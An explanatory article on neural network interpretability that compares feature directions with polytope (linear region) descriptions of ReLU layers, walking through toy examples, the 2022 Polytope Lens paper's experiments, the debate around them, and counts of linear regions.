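# Why polytope geometry has not displaced feature directions in neural network interpretability

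## Two ways to describe what a layer represents: directions and regions

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good. Since no programmer chooses the weights, nobody knows in advance how the trained network will work. In the field of mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to find out by taking trained networks apart and describing the pieces in terms people can understand, which requires deciding what the pieces are.

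Most interpretability researchers treat a concept as a direction. Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions, and moving that point in a particular direction means "more dog" or "more past tense". A smaller body of work starts from the fact that many networks divide this space into flat-sided regions (polytopes) and apply a different simple formula in each. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Conjecture, proposed the regions as the better unit of description, but the field mostly stayed with directions.

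### What a layer computes

A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers) and outputs another. The numbers in the output are the layer's activations, and each possible output is a point in its activation space. A layer that outputs 1,000 numbers has an activation space of 1,000 dimensions.

Each of those numbers comes from one unit, or neuron. The unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results, adds a fixed number (its bias) and applies a simple function to the total. In a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, that function is ReLU(u) = max(u, 0), which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The unit is "on" when its total is above zero and "off" otherwise.

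Without the ReLUs, a layer computes Wx + b, an affine map that multiplies the input by a matrix and adds a fixed vector. Doubling the input doubles the output only when b is zero, which makes the map linear. Chaining two affine maps gives another affine map, W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂). A hundred layers without ReLUs could therefore do no more than one layer can, so anything a deep network gains from its depth comes from units switching on and off.

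A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers move information between tokens by taking, for each position, a weighted average of vectors computed from other positions. The weights depend on what the streams contain. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately and contain the units that switch on and off, often with a smoother function than ReLU. Before each attention or MLP layer, a normalisation step rescales the running vector to a standard size.

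### Features as directions

Some units respond to one thing and are called monosemantic, but others respond to several unrelated things and are called polysemantic. Black and colleagues show two polysemantic units. One, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responds to dog noses and metal poles, and maybe to boats. The other, in the language model GPT2-Medium, responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions.

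The usual solution is to look at combinations of units. A feature direction is a fixed direction in activation space that represents one concept, and the length along it represents the concept's strength. *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 Anthropic paper by Elhage, Hume and colleagues, gives the standard statement. Each feature has a direction W₁, W₂ and so on, and when several features are present at strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, the activation vector is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. The paper's example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models use for words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". This description is attractive because someone who knows the directions can study one concept at a time, and a later unit can pick out a concept with a single weighted sum.

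A layer with 1,000 units has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but networks plausibly represent many more concepts than that. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by using directions that are not at right angles. When two features' directions overlap, activating one adds an unwanted signal to the other, which is called interference.

Elhage and colleagues showed this in very small networks. They trained a network to compress five made-up features into two dimensions, then recover them, with a ReLU at the end. When the features were always present and differed in importance, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were equally important and each was present only one time in twenty, the network stored all five, with their directions forming a regular pentagon.

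The arithmetic of the pentagon is worth doing. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. Suppose the directions have length 1 and only feature 1 is present, at strength 1. A reading along either neighbouring direction gives cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and a reading along either of the two far directions gives cos 144° ≈ −0.81. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and a bias of −0.31 gets rid of the neighbours too, so feature 1 comes out alone. (The bias also weakens feature 1 itself. The trained networks make up for that with slightly longer directions.)

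When features 1 and 3 are present together, feature 2 receives 0.31 from each because it lies between them. Its total is 0.62, which leaves 0.31 after the bias is subtracted. Features 1 and 3 interfere with each other and fall to 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, and subtracting the bias then removes them from the output. The output therefore contains feature 2, even though only features 1 and 3 were present.

This is why superposition requires sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active on any one input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a recent theoretical treatment, adds a second condition, that the network can tolerate small errors. It infers that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. Superposition also requires a nonlinearity. When Elhage and colleagues removed the ReLU, superposition disappeared,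 because a purely linear network never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions. So the account in terms of directions already relies on units switching off on the right inputs.

Superposition also makes feature directions hard to find, because they don't line up with single units. To look for them, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary of directions. They hope each entry will be monosemantic, even where the layer's own units are not.

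### Building a polytope

A ReLU unit with weights w and bias b is on where w·x + b is above zero and off where it is below. The boundary between the two is a hyperplane, which is a line if the input has two dimensions and a plane if it has three. The weights determine which way the hyperplane faces, and *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024) gives its distance from the origin as the absolute value of b divided by the length of w.

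Two units are enough to show how regions arise:

A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2)

B = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Unit A's boundary is the line x₁ + x₂ = 2, which lies 2/√2, or about 1.4, from the origin. Unit B has no bias, so its boundary, the diagonal x₁ = x₂, passes through the origin. The lines cross at (1, 1) and divide the plane into four wedges. Each wedge has a two-digit spline code, with the first digit for A and the second for B, where 1 means the unit is on and 0 means it is off. The four codes are 11, 10, 01 and 00.

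No unit switches on or off inside a wedge, so the ReLUs drop out of the formula. In 11 the output is (x₁ + x₂ − 2, x₁ − x₂). In 01 unit A is off and the output is (0, x₁ − x₂). In 10 it is (x₁ + x₂ − 2, 0), and in 00 it is (0, 0). All four are affine maps that differ only in which units' rows are zero. Neighboring maps agree on the boundary between their wedges, so the output never jumps. On the line x₁ + x₂ = 2, for example, A's total is zero, so A outputs zero whether it counts as on or off.

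Each wedge is a polytope, also called a linear region. It is a flat-sided region in which the same units are on, so the network acts as one affine map. A polytope can extend to infinity, as all four of these do.

The same procedure works for any input to any ReLU network. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020) describes it. The procedure runs the input through the network and records which units are on. It then sets the rows of all the other units to zero and multiplies everything out, which leaves a single matrix and a single vector. The on/off pattern also gives a list of inequalities, each requiring one unit's total to be above or below zero. The points that satisfy all of them are exactly the points of the polytope.

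Deeper layers complicate the shapes. Add a unit C to a second layer, fed by A and B:

C = ReLU(A + B − 1)

In the space of A's and B's outputs, C's boundary is the straight line A + B = 1. Traced back to the original plane, it bends:

- In 01, where only B is on, the boundary is x₁ − x₂ = 1, a diagonal rising to the right.
- In 11 it is 2x₁ − 2 = 1, or x₁ = 1.5, a vertical segment.
- In 10, where only A is on, it is x₁ + x₂ = 3, a diagonal rising to the left.
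- In 00 both outputs are zero, A + B can't reach 1, and the boundary never enters.

C's boundary turns at (1.5, 0.5), on A's boundary, and at (1.5, 1.5), on B's. A boundary from a later layer can only change direction where it meets a boundary from an earlier one. C splits each wedge it crosses in two, making seven polytopes, one of which (A and B on, C off) is a closed triangle. Of the eight possible three-digit codes, only 001 is missing, because C is never on when A and B are both off. *Deep ReLU Programming* (2020) analyzes almost the same network and also finds seven regions. Codes can also be missing within a single layer. Sattelberg and colleagues give an example in which two units have parallel boundaries that divide the plane into three bands, so the fourth code never occurs.

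Hanin and Rolnick (2019) call these boundaries "bent hyperplanes" in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*. They prove that each region with a single on/off pattern is convex, however deep the network, so a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Much of the literature does not distinguish these regions from the areas over which the network is a single affine map. When two neighbouring patterns produce the same affine map, that area is larger than either region and may not be convex.

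The same construction can start at a middle layer instead of the network's input. The on/off states of every unit from that layer to a chosen later one divide the space of vectors entering the middle layer into regions. Black and colleagues define a spline code as the list of these states, with one digit for each unit in the chosen layers. The code identifies both a region of activation space and a pathway through the layers that follow. The number of regions grows very quickly as units are added, but finding the code for any one input takes little computation.

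### What happens when a vector gets longer

If a vector's direction represents a concept and its length represents the concept's strength, stretching the vector should change how much of the concept is present, but not which concept it is. We can test this with just units A and B by using the direction (1, 0.5) at three scales, first with A's bias of −2 and then without it.

| Scale | Input | Spline code (with bias) | Output with the bias | Output without the bias |
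|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 01 | (0, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 11 | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| 4 | (4, 2) | 11 | (4, 2) | (6, 2) |

With the bias in place, scaling the input changes the output's direction, even though the input's direction stays the same. At scale 1 the output is all B. At scale 2 it is half A and half B, and at scale 4 it has twice as much A as B. Someone who read concepts from the output's direction would find three different mixtures, although the input was one concept at three strengths.

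Part of the change comes from crossing a boundary. The input reaches the line x₁ + x₂ = 2 at scale 4/3, and there A switches on. But the output direction also differs between scales 2 and 4, which lie in the same polytope, because the map in 11 is affine rather than linear. Its fixed part, (−2, 0), doesn't grow with the input. Within a polytope, a given step always changes the output by the same amount. Every extra unit of scale adds (1.5, 0.5) to the output in 11, and (0, 0.5) in 01. Black and colleagues expect interpretable directions to be scale invariant within each polytope. This holds exactly for steps but only approximately for whole vectors, and the approximation improves as the vector gets longer and the fixed part matters less.

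Without the bias, A's output is three times B's at every scale. Both boundaries now pass through the origin, so every region is a cone, which contains every positive multiple of any point in it. The output within each region also has no constant term. Nair and Hinton used this property in *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2010). Brightening an image by some factor can't switch a zero-bias unit on or off, even through many layers of such units. So when they built a network to judge whether two photographs showed the same face, they left the biases out of its hidden units and compared the resulting activations by the angle between them. Multiplying every pixel by the same positive number then doesn't change the result.

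Most networks have biases, so a feature direction keeps its meaning only within a certain set of activations, its range of validity. The two-unit example can't show how wide that range is, because a bias of −2 is large relative to an input of (1, 0.5) but trivial relative to one of (100, 50). The output for the larger input would be (148, 50), which is very nearly in the ratio of three to one. How much the effect matters in a real network depends on how its biases compare with the activations that real inputs produce, and on where the boundaries fall among those activations.

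### Where the region picture comes from

The mathematics is older than its use in interpretability. Black and colleagues trace the geometric picture to the same 2010 paper by Nair and Hinton, who wanted an efficient way to model complicated data. A zero-bias unit corresponds to a plane through the centre of a sphere. In a space with enough dimensions, N such planes can cut the sphere's surface into 2^N regions, each with its own linear model, so a modest number of weights can produce an enormous number of models. According to Black and colleagues, Razvan Pascanu, Guido Montúfar and Yoshua Bengio followed in 2014 with a fuller theoretical analysis of how many regions a network can have. A year later, Rupesh Srivastava and colleagues clustered the on/off codes in the final layer of a small network that classified handwritten digits, an early use of the codes for interpretation.

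Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) gave the general theory in *A Spline Theory of Deep Learning*. An affine spline is a continuous function made of affine pieces, one for each region of its input space. A ReLU unit is a very simple example, the maximum of the constant 0 and the affine function w·x + b. Taking the maximum selects the right piece automatically, so the regions don't have to be specified. A layer is then a list of such maxima (a "max-affine spline operator"), and a network is a chain of layers. For any given input, the network's output is therefore an affine transformation of that input. They interpret each row of the transformation as a template for one class, which the network compares with the input. In *Mad Max* (2018), a longer version of the work, they measured how similar two images are from the network's perspective by comparing the regions the images fall into.

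This picture is still in use. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) restates the central theorem, that a network with piecewise-linear units divides its input space into a finite number of convex polytopes and applies one affine map in each. Balestriero and colleagues say that their analysis does not fully cover transformers, although transformers contain such networks as building blocks.

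In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, "polytope" refers to the shape formed by the tips of the feature directions, such as the pentagon above, not to a region of activation space. Their paper and the one by Black and colleagues both came out in September 2022. According to Black and colleagues, the spline picture had by then gone largely unnoticed in the wider interpretability field, especially in work on language models, where researchers were still trying to explain networks through single neurons or directions.

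## The case for polytopes and its first tests

Black and colleagues posted their proposal on 23 September 2022 on the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers discuss technical work. They accepted that some directions have a clear meaning, and they credited the direction view with helping other researchers understand parts of an image classifier well enough to rebuild some of those parts by hand. But they argued that a researcher who knows exactly which directions are active in one layer can still be wrong about what the next layers will do with them.

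### Three claims about directions

The complaint has three parts. They are separate enough that one could be right and another wrong, so each needs a name.

The scaling claim is that lengthening an activation vector can change its meaning to later layers. The two-unit example showed how this happens in principle. Black and colleagues showed it in an image classifier by scaling up the hidden activations that a photograph of a cougar produced. In a purely linear network, this would multiply every class score by the same amount, so the top class would stay the same. The real network's prediction changed to cheetah. They interpreted this result cautiously. A cheetah is still a big cat, and the classes that appeared under scaling were quite often, though not always, related to the original, so the direction seems to have kept a good part of its meaning.

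Some readers thought the experiment unfair, since nobody trains a network on activations several times their normal length. Black and colleagues agreed, and said this was the point. They claimed that a feature direction is valid only within some range, which the direction view doesn't specify. The sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … puts no upper or lower limit on x₁. Lee Sharkey, one of the two lead authors, wrote in the forum discussion that many ways of looking at a network make the scaling result unsurprising. It is surprising only to someone who treats features as directions and leaves out the limits.

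They wanted to know the limits so that they could tell when a model might start to behave unpredictably. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues had already noted, in a 2021 study of the language model BERT, that many directions that looked meaningful everywhere might be meaningful only locally.

The interference claim is the most ambitious. Black and colleagues argue that even with a perfect dictionary, which has one direction for every feature a layer represents, researchers couldn't say in general what the next layer will do. Their reason is that every combination of active features produces its own pattern of interference, and each pattern switches different units on and off.

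The pentagon of five features illustrates their point. Features 1 and 3 together produced a false feature 2, but features 1 and 2 together are recovered correctly. Each adds 0.31 to the other, which cancels the bias exactly, and the other three readings are all negative. Someone who knew all five directions exactly would still have to calculate which features each pair produces. A dictionary of 1,000 features has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, too many for anyone to check one by one.

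They concluded that nonlinear units force researchers to use local bases instead of global ones. A basis here is the set of directions used to describe an activation vector, and a local one is good for only part of the space. They also allowed that a dictionary might be enough to predict a network's behaviour if interference is always negligible on the inputs the network receives.

So the claim depends on how large interference is in real networks, which they did not measure. They argued indirectly that it matters, because networks contain polysemantic units and large networks perform far better than linear ones. The second argument is weak, because a network could outperform a linear model entirely through useful nonlinear steps and still keep interference small.

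### Regions as the units of meaning

Black and colleagues wanted to treat groups of nearby polytopes as features, rather than give each polytope its own meaning. They compared single polytopes to atoms and these groups to molecules.

Two polytopes that share a boundary have spline codes that differ in one digit, because only one unit switches at the boundary. Their affine maps therefore differ only by that unit's contribution. The number of digits in which two codes differ, called the Hamming distance, should then roughly track how differently the network treats the two regions. A network can then treat two inputs alike by mapping them to nearby polytopes.

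Black and colleagues said that polytopes modify the direction view without entirely replacing it. Vectors in nearby polytopes usually point in similar directions, and the polytope and direction descriptions coincide inside a single polytope.

Inferring that a network treats two points similarly because their codes differ by one digit requires an assumption about the weights, as units A and B show. Crossing from wedge 01 into wedge 11 changes the first row of the matrix from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The Frobenius norm of that change (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is √2, or about 1.4. Multiplying A's weights and bias by 100 leaves the boundary and every code the same but makes the change in the matrix 100 times as large. Sharkey conceded in the forum discussion that, with no limit on the weights, the difference across a single boundary can be arbitrarily large. Counting boundaries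 ignores the size of these differences. One commenter suggested measuring how much the network's derivative changes between two points, which would capture the difference directly.

At least for ReLU networks, the polytope description is mathematically exact, unlike the direction view. But Black and colleagues acknowledged that polytopes are much harder to reason about than directions, and would be worth using only if they predicted more. They made three predictions and tested them on InceptionV1 and GPT-2 small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model.

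### Clusters that mean one thing

The first prediction in "Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" was that a polysemantic direction would overlap with several regions, each with a single meaning. To find such regions, the paper used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that treats each crowded area in a cloud of points as a cluster.

Sharkey explained that for GPT-2 small, the researchers took six evenly spaced tokens from each 1,024-token stretch of text, skipping the first hundred, and recorded all 3,072 hidden units of an MLP layer at each token. For InceptionV1, they picked a single position in the image grid and recorded every channel there (a channel is one kind of unit, repeated across the image). Each token or image became one point, and the researchers looked at what the points in each cluster had in common.

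Black and colleagues report that "the majority" of clusters were monosemantic, giving examples but no percentage. Some clusters in InceptionV1 contained particular kinds of animal. GPT-2 small had clusters for strings of DNA letters and, in its later layers, for specific emotional states.

They then clustered the spline codes alone by Hamming distance, without the activation values, and again got meaningful clusters. An early layer of GPT-2 small put "http" and "https" together, apparently as part of assembling words from tokens. In later layers, one cluster contained the names that medical papers give to groups of patients. Other clusters contained decimal points, spans of time, and references to figures and tables in scientific documents. The researchers were mildly surprised that this worked, because a code leaves out how strongly each unit fires, but the thousands of inequalities behind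 a code confine the activation vector to a small part of the space.

The researchers said in a footnote that the choice of algorithm didn't matter, since any method that groups sufficiently close activations should give monosemantic clusters. That is probably true, and it makes the result hard to use as evidence for polytopes. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, raised this objection in the forum discussion. After learning that the experiment had clustered whole vectors rather than projections onto one direction, he distinguished two possible findings. One is that a network places similar inputs close together, which he found fairly intuitive. The other is that clustering examples by how far their activations extend along a single polysemantic direction gives clusters that are each clearly meaningful. He said the second finding would have been surprising, and strong evidence for the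 polytope hypothesis.

Nanda was right about the polytope experiment. Its clusters can't favour either view, because the direction view predicts them too. If an activation vector is a sum of feature directions, then two inputs with the same features at similar strengths have activation vectors that are close together.

His proposed test is less decisive than he suggested, because failing it would not refute the polytope view. One meaning could be centred on the point (2, 5) and another on (2, −5). Both have the value 2 along the horizontal direction, so projecting onto that direction mixes them completely, although they are far apart in the plane. Black and colleagues' prediction requires only that each region overlap with the direction, and these two do.

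Passing the test would not settle the matter either. Suppose a unit overlaps strongly with the direction for dog noses and weakly with the direction for metal poles. If both features usually occur at a strength near 1, a dog nose might produce an activation of 0.9 and a pole 0.4. The unit's activations would then form two meaningful clusters, which the direction view would explain without polytopes.

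Two later papers come close to running Nanda's test, both on single units. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divides the activations of units in image classifiers into ranges and gives each range a label such as "Black OR Blue OR Sky". In a manual inspection of 128 randomly chosen units, about 85% fired for unrelated concepts somewhere in their activation range, and about 15% fired for related concepts throughout. An earlier study by Mu and Andreas, which looked only at the highest activations, found that 31% of units were polysemantic. So a unit that seems to have one meaning at its highest activations often has others at lower ones. However, some ranges had labels that were little more than lists of colours, which the paper counts as unspecialised.

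*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) takes a similar approach to language models. For the units most important to a Llama-family model on a set of news articles, the activations for different concepts formed separate peaks with limited overlap. Less important units had more overlap. In GPT-2, most of a small sample of polysemantic units had distinct average activations for different concepts, but in at least one unit the activation ranges overlapped completely.

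These results make it fairly likely that how strongly a unit fires often gives some information about which of its meanings is present. They don't show that polytope boundaries are the cause, because the difference between 0.9 and 0.4 in the example above would produce the same pattern. The stronger interpretation has spread anyway. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes the polytope proposal as the view that meaning is monosemantic over regions even where directions are polysemantic, and uses this idea of local coherence in its own method of reading a model one input at a time. This is a fair description of what Black and colleagues argued, but their clustering experiment established only the part about regions.

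### Directions that held up

The researchers also looked for evidence against their own view. If a strong version of the polytope view is right, even a well-chosen direction should cross many boundaries and change its meaning along the way. They used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates every activation vector as a sum of shared directions, added in various amounts and never subtracted. They extracted 64 of these directions from layer 4 of GPT-2 small, and separately clustered the spline codes of the same layer.

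They then measured the cosine similarity between each NMF direction and every clustered activation, and drew a histogram for each direction, coloured by cluster. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths, so weak and strong activations along the same direction end up in the same part of the histogram. If the direction's meaning changed with activation strength, clusters with unrelated meanings should have appeared there side by side.

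The NMF directions were largely monosemantic, even though individual units in the layer were highly polysemantic. Results for InceptionV1 were similar. Black and colleagues concluded that some feature directions stay coherent across all the polytopes in a layer.

This is the most informative result in the paper, because the strong form of the polytope view predicted something else. However, the histograms include only the activations with the largest similarities, so they give little evidence about vectors in which an NMF direction is one weak component among many. The activations also came from ordinary text, so the test did not cover the abnormal lengths at which the classification changed from cougar to cheetah. Within the normal range, though, the first search for good directions found them.

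The histograms are also close to the plots Nanda wanted. Drawing the same histograms for polysemantic directions, with raw projections instead of angles, would have taken little extra work.

### Boundaries between classes

Next they predicted that a network would place more boundaries between things with different meanings than between things with the same meaning. They had two reasons. If units switch off to silence interference, there should be boundaries between features whose directions overlap. And classifiers often have to fold the data to separate classes that no flat boundary can separate.

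If one class lies at −1 and 1 on a line and the other lies at 0, no single cut-off on x separates them. ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) folds the line at 0 and gives the distance from zero, and a cut-off of 0.5 on that distance separates the classes. The fold is at 0, where the second class lies, and the class boundaries are at −0.5 and 0.5. So the folding argument is a reason to expect polytope boundaries near the data that a network has to separate, but only a weak reason to expect them exactly where one class ends and another begins.

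"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" first looked for a pattern by mapping the input space of inception5a, a late layer of InceptionV1. This space has 832 × 7 × 7 = 40,768 dimensions, so the paper took a flat slice containing the activation vectors of three images and computed the spline code at every point of a 4,096 × 4,096 grid. In the smoothed map, boundaries were densest between the three images. But there were far too many boundaries to make out any differences by eye, so the paper turned to measurement.

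For each pair of images, they calculated the density of boundaries by dividing the Hamming distance between the two spline codes by the ordinary distance between the two activation vectors. The division is necessary because images of different classes lie further apart and would have more boundaries between them anyway. They then expressed each density as a share of the average over all pairs.

In the trained network, pairs from the same class had a lower density than pairs from different classes. Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that the groups are equally spread out, gave t(1873.3) = −14.7, with p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶. The gap was absent in an untrained network and widened towards the output of the trained one. This widening fits the idea that later layers represent things more relevant to an image's class, such as the fur and faces that pictures of dogs share even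 when they have few lines and curves in common.

The p-value makes the result look stronger than it is. With this many pairs, even a slight difference can produce a very small p-value. Black and colleagues call the difference small, and note in their caption that the chart's vertical axis begins at 80%, which makes the gap look wider. The test also treats the pairs as independent, although one image can appear in many of them.

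The comparison with an untrained network is also imperfect. In an appendix, "Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" reports that the untrained InceptionV1 gave the same output for different inputs. The paper suggests that a quirk of the version used, perhaps its normalisation, may be the cause, but does not investigate.

Another experiment in the paper's appendices moved gradually from one image's activations to another's, estimating polytope density at each position from 150 random points around it. Density was highest in the middle of the path, where the network's answer changed most often, but the paper calls this trend relatively weak and the evidence tentative. On average over 200 such paths, density rose around the midpoint in lower layers, which the paper attributes to the path leaving the area where real activations lie. In later layers, density fell and flattened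 out.

So boundaries seem related to meaning. But the gap is an average over thousands of units and many pairs, and no one could use it to find the edge of a particular concept.

### Scaling and the shell

The last prediction was meant to supply the range over which a feature direction is valid, which the direction view lacks. If polytope boundaries set that range, then scaling an activation vector should change the network's answer where the vector passes through a dense band of boundaries.

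Black and colleagues scaled activations in an early layer, inception3a, and plotted boundary density alongside the class scores. When they shrank an activation vector towards zero, it passed through a band of dense boundaries that peaked about halfway to the origin. They found the same band in every direction they tried, as though a shell surrounded the origin. When they stretched the vector, it crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, but the predicted class often kept changing. Sharkey added that boundaries extend beyond the shell, which is just a zone that many of them pass through.

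They judged the prediction partly supported because the boundaries marked the inner limit of the range but not the outer one. Even this may be too generous, since the shell also appeared around directions made of random noise. A random direction has no particular concept whose range the shell could mark, so at best the shell is a general lower limit on the length of activations.

Some boundaries must lie in that stretch. At scale zero all activation vectors are the same point, so any unit whose state differs between the image and the origin must switch somewhere on the way. This does not explain why the switches bunch together. The researchers suspected an effect of high-dimensional geometry, in which nearly all the volume of a ball lies close to its surface, but were not sure.

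The shell was absent in untrained networks. This might be because it reflects something learned, or simply because networks often begin training with biases at zero. When biases are zero, every region is a cone, so scaling a vector crosses no boundaries.

The failure at large scales is also simple to explain, because the leading class can change inside a single polytope. There, each class score is an affine function of the scale s, meaning a multiple of s plus a constant. Suppose the cougar's score is s + 4 and the cheetah's is 2s + 1. At the normal scale of 1, the cougar leads by 5 to 3. At a scale of 3 the two are level at 7, and beyond that the cheetah leads, even though no unit has switched on or off. Black and colleagues similarly suggested that very long activation vectors can move a long way even when the maps they pass through change little.

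This is a problem in principle for the prediction, because the borders between a classifier's answers are places where two scores are equal, and these need not be places where a unit's total is zero. The experiment did not contradict the scaling claim, since stretching a vector did change the answer, and it did not contradict the range claim either. It did contradict the proposal that counting boundaries would reveal where the range ends.

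### Does the direction view assume linearity?

Black and colleagues described the direction view as assuming that representations are linear and therefore valid everywhere. Nanda also replied that the view does not assume this.

Nanda thought that normalisation, the rescaling step before each transformer layer, would push networks towards using directions. Sharkey answered that meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes can coexist. If every boundary passed through the origin, for example, polytopes would in effect be directions. He said the polytope lens becomes relevant only for what perfectly linear models can't account for.

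Nanda objected to that last step. As he understands it, people who work with directions assume that the directions are interpretable both before and after a nonlinear operation, and that the operation turns meaningful directions into new meaningful ones. They never assumed that networks are linear. Circuit analysis is meant to explain how the operation produces the new directions. A linear operation couldn't produce them, because it can only recombine existing directions.

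His example was his own work on a small transformer that learned modular addition, which means adding two numbers and giving the remainder after division by a fixed number. Nanda found that the transformer represented each number as an angle, with directions for the angle's sine and cosine. After the nonlinear steps, it had directions for the sine and cosine of the sum of the two angles. Computing the second set from the first requires multiplication, because cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. No linear map can multiply two of its inputs.

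He also pointed out that any ReLU network cuts its space into polytopes, even one with random weights that has learned nothing. The polytope description can therefore be exact without polytopes being a good unit for interpretation. That depends on whether they help people understand what a network is doing. Nanda told AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, that interpretability's core goal is to look at a finished network and be really good at understanding what it does and why.

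This correction is sound. The standard account of superposition already relies on a ReLU to remove interference, so the nonlinearity of networks is no objection to it. But the reply doesn't refute the range claim or the interference claim, as a small circuit shows. Let x₁ be the strength of "dog" and x₂ the strength of "asleep", each either 0 or 1, and let a unit compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). It outputs 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. The unit combines two meaningful directions into a third, "sleeping dog", as Nanda described, and we can understand it without listing any polytopes.

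If "dog" occurs at strength 2 with "asleep" absent, the unit computes 2 + 0 − 1 = 1 and wrongly signals a sleeping dog. The explanation in terms of directions was therefore correct only up to a certain strength. Interference can cause a similar error. If an unrelated feature overlaps with "asleep" and adds 0.3 to its reading, "dog" at strength 1 produces 1 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.3, a weak false signal of a sleeping dog. Nanda's answer works as long as real strengths stay within limits and interference stays small. He did not argue in the thread that these conditions hold, nor had Black and colleagues shown otherwise.

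### Gains and costs

They wrote that taking nonlinearity seriously had "cost us rather a lot", because they had given up the convenience of directions that hold everywhere for directions that hold only locally. They weren't sure the gains were worth it. If networks mostly use linear representations, they wrote, then a global feature direction is a good enough approximation and polytopes add relatively little. Their NMF result suggested that this was the case.

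Black and colleagues sketched what an explanation based on polytopes might look like. Two photographs of cats can produce very different activations in an early layer and similar ones near the output, so the layers between must carry separate regions to the same place. In other cases, a network must separate inputs that start close together but mean different things. Black and colleagues called this movement "representational flow" and hoped to explain networks in terms of it, but they did not do so for an actual network. Such an explanation could include the fact that two vectors with the same direction but different lengths can take different routes, which a list of directions leaves out.

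They also wondered whether the idea might explain adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that fool a network. These changes might carry the input across unusually many boundaries. Sharkey admitted that this is somewhat circular, because a boundary is by definition a place where a unit switches on or off. The paper leaves other questions open, including how to treat attention and how to break the meaning of a region into parts.

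For further work, they suggested a compromise with the direction view. They thought a sparse dictionary would be a crucial step towards understanding superposition but would still not account for scale. So they proposed looking for a dictionary in the spline codes, where each entry would be a pattern of units switching together across several layers. Sharkey expected these patterns to interact, so adding them up would not always work. Sharkey did not yet know how to get around that.

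## Regions are too many to list and do not combine

The huge number of polytopes only partly explains why they have not caught on. Black and colleagues admitted that such numbers "become quite hard to talk about", and a researcher who had to label the regions one at a time would never finish. A worse problem is that knowing what two regions mean doesn't tell anyone how to combine them, which would be true even if there were only a few thousand regions.

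### Regions in a single layer

Ten units that take the same two numbers as input define ten lines on a plane. The first line makes two regions. The first line cuts the second into two pieces, and each piece splits one region, making four. In the same way, the earlier lines cut the kth line into k pieces, so it adds k regions. Ten lines therefore make 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56 regions, provided no two are parallel and no three meet at one point. This condition is called general position, and random lines almost certainly satisfy it.

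Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, give the general formula, which they credit to a 1975 result by Zaslavsky. The number of regions that n hyperplanes in general position make in d dimensions is

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. For n = 10 and d = 2 this is 1 + 10 + 45 = 56. Ten units have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible spline codes, so about 95% of the codes belong to no region. All the codes occur only when the layer has no more units than inputs.

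An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 units, each of which takes 768 inputs. Its units are smoother than ReLUs, but a ReLU layer of the same size would have about 4 × 10⁷⁴⁸ regions. Only roughly one in 10¹⁷⁶ of the about 6 × 10⁹²⁴ possible codes belongs to a region, but there are still far too many regions to list.

### What depth adds

Montúfar and colleagues showed that depth can make the number of regions grow much faster. They compare a layer to a fold in a sheet of paper. The layer maps several parts of its input space to the same place, so a boundary that a later layer draws on the folded sheet appears in each of those parts when the sheet is unfolded.

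Two units that read a single number are enough to make a fold:

t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5)

As x goes from 0 to 0.5, t rises from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 as x reaches 1. Feeding t into a copy of itself gives two peaks made of four straight pieces, and each further copy doubles the number of pieces. Ten copies use 20 units and have 1,024 pieces between 0 and 1. A single layer of 20 units can divide the line into at most 21 pieces.

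Reaching such a count depends on well-chosen weights. Montúfar and colleagues point out that small changes to the weights don't remove any regions, so a network with random weights has some chance of reaching it, though the chance may be tiny.

Hanin and Rolnick studied typical networks in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019). They found that in a network with random weights and biases, the average number of regions along a line segment is proportional to the number of units, regardless of depth. A unit can make many boundaries along a line only if its total crosses zero many times. The totals in the folding network do this because each copy goes from 0 to 1 and back, crossing a threshold placed in the middle. Random weights rarely produce this pattern, and a typical unit adds only a few boundaries.

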